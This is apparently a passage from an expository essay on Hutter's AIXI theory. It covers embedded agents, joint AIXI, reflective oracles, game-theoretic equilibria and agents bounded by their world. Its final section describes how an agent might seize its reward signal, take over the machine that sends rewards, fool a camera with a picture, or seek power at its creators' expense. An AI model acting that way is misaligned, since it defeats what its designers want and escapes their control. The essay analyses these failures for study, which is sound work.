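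Somebody still had to choose the horizon, which in these experiments was 2 cycles for poker, 4 for rock-paper-scissors and 12 for the grid. The depth of the trees also differed from task to task. People who know the game can make such choices sensibly, but Hutter's agent was supposed to work without that help.

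## Does the theory hold for an agent inside its environment?

Hutter's agent does its calculations on a private tape that the environment can't reach. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. A real machine, however, is embedded in its environment. Its processor is subject to the same physics as everything around it, and other things in the environment can overheat it, read its memory or reprogram it.

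### When the world can reach the agent's workings

Suppose that AIXI controls a robot that can press a switch that damages its processor, after which the robot always performs action 0. AIXI can represent this damage, even though its planning assumes that it will choose the best action after every future percept. Its class of candidates includes a program that, once the robot has pressed the switch, ignores the robot's actions and calculates percepts as if each action were 0. Under this program, pressing the switch has the correct value. However, the damage is still a trap like hell in Hutter's example, because AIXI may not learn about it in time to avoid it.

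The problem is worse if the environment can read the agent's program. In an invented example, the agent can take or decline a reward of 1 in cycle 2. Before cycle 1, a scanner reads the program and predicts which it will do. The agent receives 10 in cycle 1 if its program is going to decline, and nothing otherwise. Declining therefore yields 10 in total, while taking the reward yields 1. Yet an agent that plans backwards from the last cycle will take the reward, because by cycle 2 the first payoff can't change.

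Hutter's model excludes the scanner because it doesn't allow percepts to depend on later actions. The scanner responds to the agent's policy, and the recursion can't find the best policy if percepts depend on anything other than the history and the latest action. This objection therefore affects the definition of optimal behaviour itself.

Another problem is that AIXI is incomputable. If a screen in the room kept displaying what AIXI would do after various other histories, no program in AIXI's class could predict the screen for ever. Optimal behaviour in a known environment is still defined, because optimal values exist whether or not a program can calculate them. But AIXI's learning guarantees assume that the true environment is in its class, and this one isn't.

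### One distribution over actions and percepts

The most direct remedy is to let the candidate programs print the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Each program then describes a whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and the agent uses Solomonoff's prior for sequences, here written ξᵤ. After history h and action a, it gives percept e the probability

ξᵤ(e | h a) = ξᵤ(h a e) / ξᵤ(h a).

Wyeth and Hutter use the name "joint AIXI" for the agent that plans with these probabilities. Researchers had usually assumed it would fail, but nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

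Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about which program it is in. Suppose two programs are equally likely. In the first, the agent performs action 0 with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. In the second, it performs action 0 with probability 0.1 and always gets 0. Ordinary AIXI is indifferent between the actions, because its action doesn't change the programs' weights. Joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9 after action 0 and 0.1 after action 1, so it chooses action 0, even though the action doesn't affect the reward in either program.

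Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. It recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. Moving from AIXI to joint AIXI therefore also changes what counts as the best action.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment, in which the actions are 0 and 1 and the reward always equals the action. Their proof uses the 2011 result mentioned earlier, on sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before. For some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives the correct reward never settles at 1, and the product of these probabilities over all cycles falls to zero. For ordinary AIXI, the product can't fall below the positive weight of the program that copies the action.

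Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one repairs this failure. The rescaled version learns to predict every deterministic computable environment that never stops, whatever actions the agent takes. Joint AIXI therefore fails in the copying environment because it keeps giving a noticeable probability to there being no next percept, not because it keeps expecting the wrong reward. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to random environments, but they leave the question open.

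The failure also requires an adversary to choose an incomputable sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. They assumed the worst case because the agent's actions don't come from its own distribution, so they had no useful guarantee about those actions.

They also describe a mixture that avoids the problem. It keeps the same programs but updates their weights only by how well they predict percepts given the actions. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as AIXI's mixture does, so it also learns the copying environment. The proven failure therefore counts against one way of putting the agent into its own model, not against the idea in general.

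### When the other agents are learning too

An agent's environment may contain other agents that are trying to predict it. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game learn to predict each other if each player's prior gives some weight to the others' actual policies. The players then approach an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy. Kalai and Lehrer called this condition on the priors a grain of truth, and AIQI's theorem requires a version of it.

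The condition is hard to satisfy, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example where it holds. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Defecting always gives a player a higher reward in the current round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only policies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about such policies is itself one of them, so the condition holds.

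It fails if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move. After a defection, a player may benefit from cooperating again to find out whether the opponent will cooperate in return. A policy that does this is neither tit for tat nor one of the original policies, so neither player has considered it. Adding it to the list changes both players' beliefs and therefore their best responses, which may again be missing from the list. Meulemans and colleagues describe this loop as the core of the problem. A solution needs a class of policies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

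AIXI's class of environments contains every computable opponent, but AIXI itself is incomputable, so if two AIXIs played each other, each would be outside the other's class. Each would still maximise its expected reward under its own prior, but the theorem that its predictions become accurate would no longer apply.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may use random numbers and query the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

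The random answers prevent contradictions. A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Leike and colleagues' candidate environments are all those that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. If a program might run forever without producing an output, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one of the possible outputs, so the probabilities add up to one. The mixture over this class is also in the class, and so is a policy that is optimal for the mixture.

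To choose between two actions worth 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(0.7 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.55

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. The oracle says yes, and the agent takes the first action. If the actions were worth the same, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle might answer at random, but then either action would be optimal. An agent that merely approximates values may never settle such a tie.

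At least one reflective oracle is limit computable. A program can find it by searching through partial oracles, which answer only the first k questions, to a limited precision. The program runs the programs in those questions for k steps each and checks the answers for contradictions. If it finds none, it moves on to k + 1 questions. Otherwise, it goes back and tries different answers. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the program goes back to each stage only finitely often, and the answers converge.

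The Bayes-optimal agents in this class are therefore limit computable too, which nobody has shown for an exactly optimal AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach to embeddedness excellent and perhaps underappreciated. But they think it is seriously limited because the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

### From accurate predictions to equilibrium

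A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, in which each player chooses heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. If the first always repeats heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, the first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern.

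But with dogmatic priors, both agents may repeat their patterns forever, even though each has the other's policy in its class. A single agent with a dogmatic prior may do the same.

If all players use Thompson sampling over this class, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 in every computable game. The guarantee covers only histories that occur. A player may never learn how the others would have reacted to moves it didn't make.

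In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues return to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian players know the game but not each other's policies. They say that the 2016 paper, which shares two authors with this one, didn't state or prove that case fully correctly. They prove that the players approach an ε-Nash equilibrium. They find this particularly surprising for games whose equilibria require players to choose at random, because Bayesian players aren't required a priori to do so.

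All players must consult the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can complete the same stuck program differently, so sharing one rules out in advance some disagreements that separate learners might have. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' beliefs about each other. The theorem shows that consistent beliefs are possible, but not how agents built separately would come to share them.

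The definition of optimal behaviour for one agent still applies when there are other players, because once we fix their policies, those players and the game together form an ordinary environment. The theorems change which environments the agent considers and what it is guaranteed to learn.

### An agent that predicts its own actions

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues published a theory that combines a joint distribution with a grain of truth. Their candidates are universes, each of which determines the agent's actions as well as its percepts. An agent that considers such universes can predict, for instance, that it will act differently after someone damages its processor.

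A new oracle answers questions about the agent's own mixture, such as whether the next bit of the history is a 1 with probability greater than p. Its definition is circular, because the mixture averages over programs that can consult the same oracle, but an oracle with consistent answers provably exists for every suitable universal prior. With such an oracle, the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities, with probability 1, in every universe that a permitted program describes.

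A program is permitted only if it works out, before printing each bit, how many questions it may ask the oracle for that bit. Agents inside these universes can therefore plan only a limited number of cycles ahead. Reflective oracles allow planning without a fixed end, and agents with different priors can share one. But they assign missing probability arbitrarily, without regard to simplicity, whereas the new oracle leaves it out. Meulemans and colleagues extend both constructions to embedded agents.

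Under a universal prior, an agent has reason to expect others to resemble it. Suppose that describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing a second, unrelated agent takes another 1,000, and an instruction to copy the first takes 20. If two universes are otherwise equally simple, the one with two copies of an agent has 2⁹⁸⁰ times the weight of the one with two unrelated agents. The agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what the other agent will do.

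This matters in the prisoner's dilemma. With invented rewards, the agent receives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 0.2 |

If the agent treats the other's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always better, by 0.4 if the other cooperates and by 0.2 if it defects. If the agent instead expects the other to make the same choice as itself with probability q, cooperating is worth 0.6q and defecting is worth 0.2q + (1 − q). The agent should then cooperate if q is above about 0.71, which includes the case of an exact copy, where q is 1.

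Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar the others are. Those beliefs can be wrong about actions the agent doesn't take. For example, an agent that always defects may never find out that its copy would have cooperated if it had cooperated itself. Meulemans and colleagues need further conditions to prove that the agents approach an equilibrium based on the real similarities.

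Whether cooperating with a copy is rational depends on whether one accepts evidential reasoning, and no theorem about prediction can settle that. Like the scanner, the copy raises a question about the definition of optimal behaviour. Hutter's recursion multiplies probabilities conditional on the action, regardless of their source. But the embedded agents treat their own actions as evidence about the world, unlike AIXI.

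### An agent smaller than its world

All the agents so far have at least as much computing power as the worlds they consider. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) instead assumes that the agent is a finite machine inside an unlimited computational world.

One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. A large enough pattern of cells can simulate any computer. The agent is a finite region of the grid, with some cells for inputs, some for outputs and some for its internal state.

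Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the outside world can influence the agent's internal state only through its inputs, that world acts as a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. An agent can therefore be made of the same stuff as its world and still meet the conditions of Hutter's interaction model. The model fails only when something gets past this boundary, as the scanner does.

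The agent's size limits what it can do. With ten bits of memory, it has at most 1,024 internal states, so if its inputs stay the same, its outputs must begin to repeat within 1,024 cycles. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that a given agent can never produce every sequence of inputs and outputs.

Limited memory also undermines expectimax, as the training example shows. The best policy for a lifetime of five cycles makes up to three attempts and is worth 7.75. An agent that remembers only its last percept can't tell its third failure from its first, so the best it can do is train until it succeeds, which is worth about 7.66. We can still define the best policy for a machine of this size, because there are finitely many policies to compare. But we can't find it by choosing the best action separately for each history, since histories that leave the machine in the same state must lead to the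 same action.

Lewandowski and colleagues don't pursue this bounded version of Hutter's objective. They replace reward with interactivity, which measures how much the agent's past helps to predict its future behaviour:

K(future) − K(future | past)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Here the string is the agent's future inputs and outputs up to some horizon. In the second term, the program may use the past. If the two terms are 800 and 300 bits, interactivity is 500 bits. Interactivity is low for an agent that always does the same thing, because its future is simple, and for one that acts at random, because using its past doesn't make the program much shorter.

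The highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent maximising a practical version of the measure does worse if it stops learning. AIXI has no reason to keep learning once it knows enough. But the practical version compares the prediction errors of a frozen predictor with those of one that keeps learning, so the difference is zero by definition if learning stops. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small agent must keep learning to collect the most reward.

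In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, and a linear predictor tried to forecast them. A deep linear network sustained its interactivity by producing a changing wave of actions, which the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. A deep network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. The linear network's interactivity increased considerably with depth but only slightly with width.

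The experiments had no external environment and no reward, so they are evidence about which networks can keep adapting, not about Hutter's problem. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent with high interactivity could learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximises reward, but they haven't proved it. Their stronger point against AIXI is that if a definition of optimal behaviour ignores the agent's size, the optimal policy may be one that no agent in the world could carry out.

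### Seizing the reward signal

A further objection, from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in 2011, is that an agent that can alter its own percepts may do better by giving itself the highest reward than by doing what its designer wanted. Wyeth and Hutter add, in their paper on value under ignorance, that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose.

This objection applies even if the agent's workings are not part of the world. A robot that takes over the machine sending its rewards is acting on an ordinary environment, and Hutter's definition correctly counts the takeover as optimal if it brings the highest total reward. The objection is to how the theory is applied, because the total reward may not measure what the designer cares about.

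Wyeth and Hutter reply by letting the designer assign a utility to each whole history of actions and percepts, with no separate reward signal. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility is continuous, meaning that two histories have almost the same utility if they are identical for long enough. The growing prize, which leaves an immortal agent without a best policy, violates this condition. A history in which the agent collects the prize in cycle 1,000,000 has a utility of almost 1. For the first 999,999 cycles, it is identical to a history in which the agent never collects the prize, which has a utility of 0.

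An agent can still have an incentive to tamper after the reward signal is removed. If its utility depends on what a camera shows, it can gain by putting a picture in front of the camera. Some utilities avoid this problem. Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for example, value surprising percepts, and an agent learns nothing from a picture it chose itself. But a designer who wants a robot to clean a room needs a utility that distinguishes a clean room from a picture of one, and the robot's history may not contain enough information to do that.
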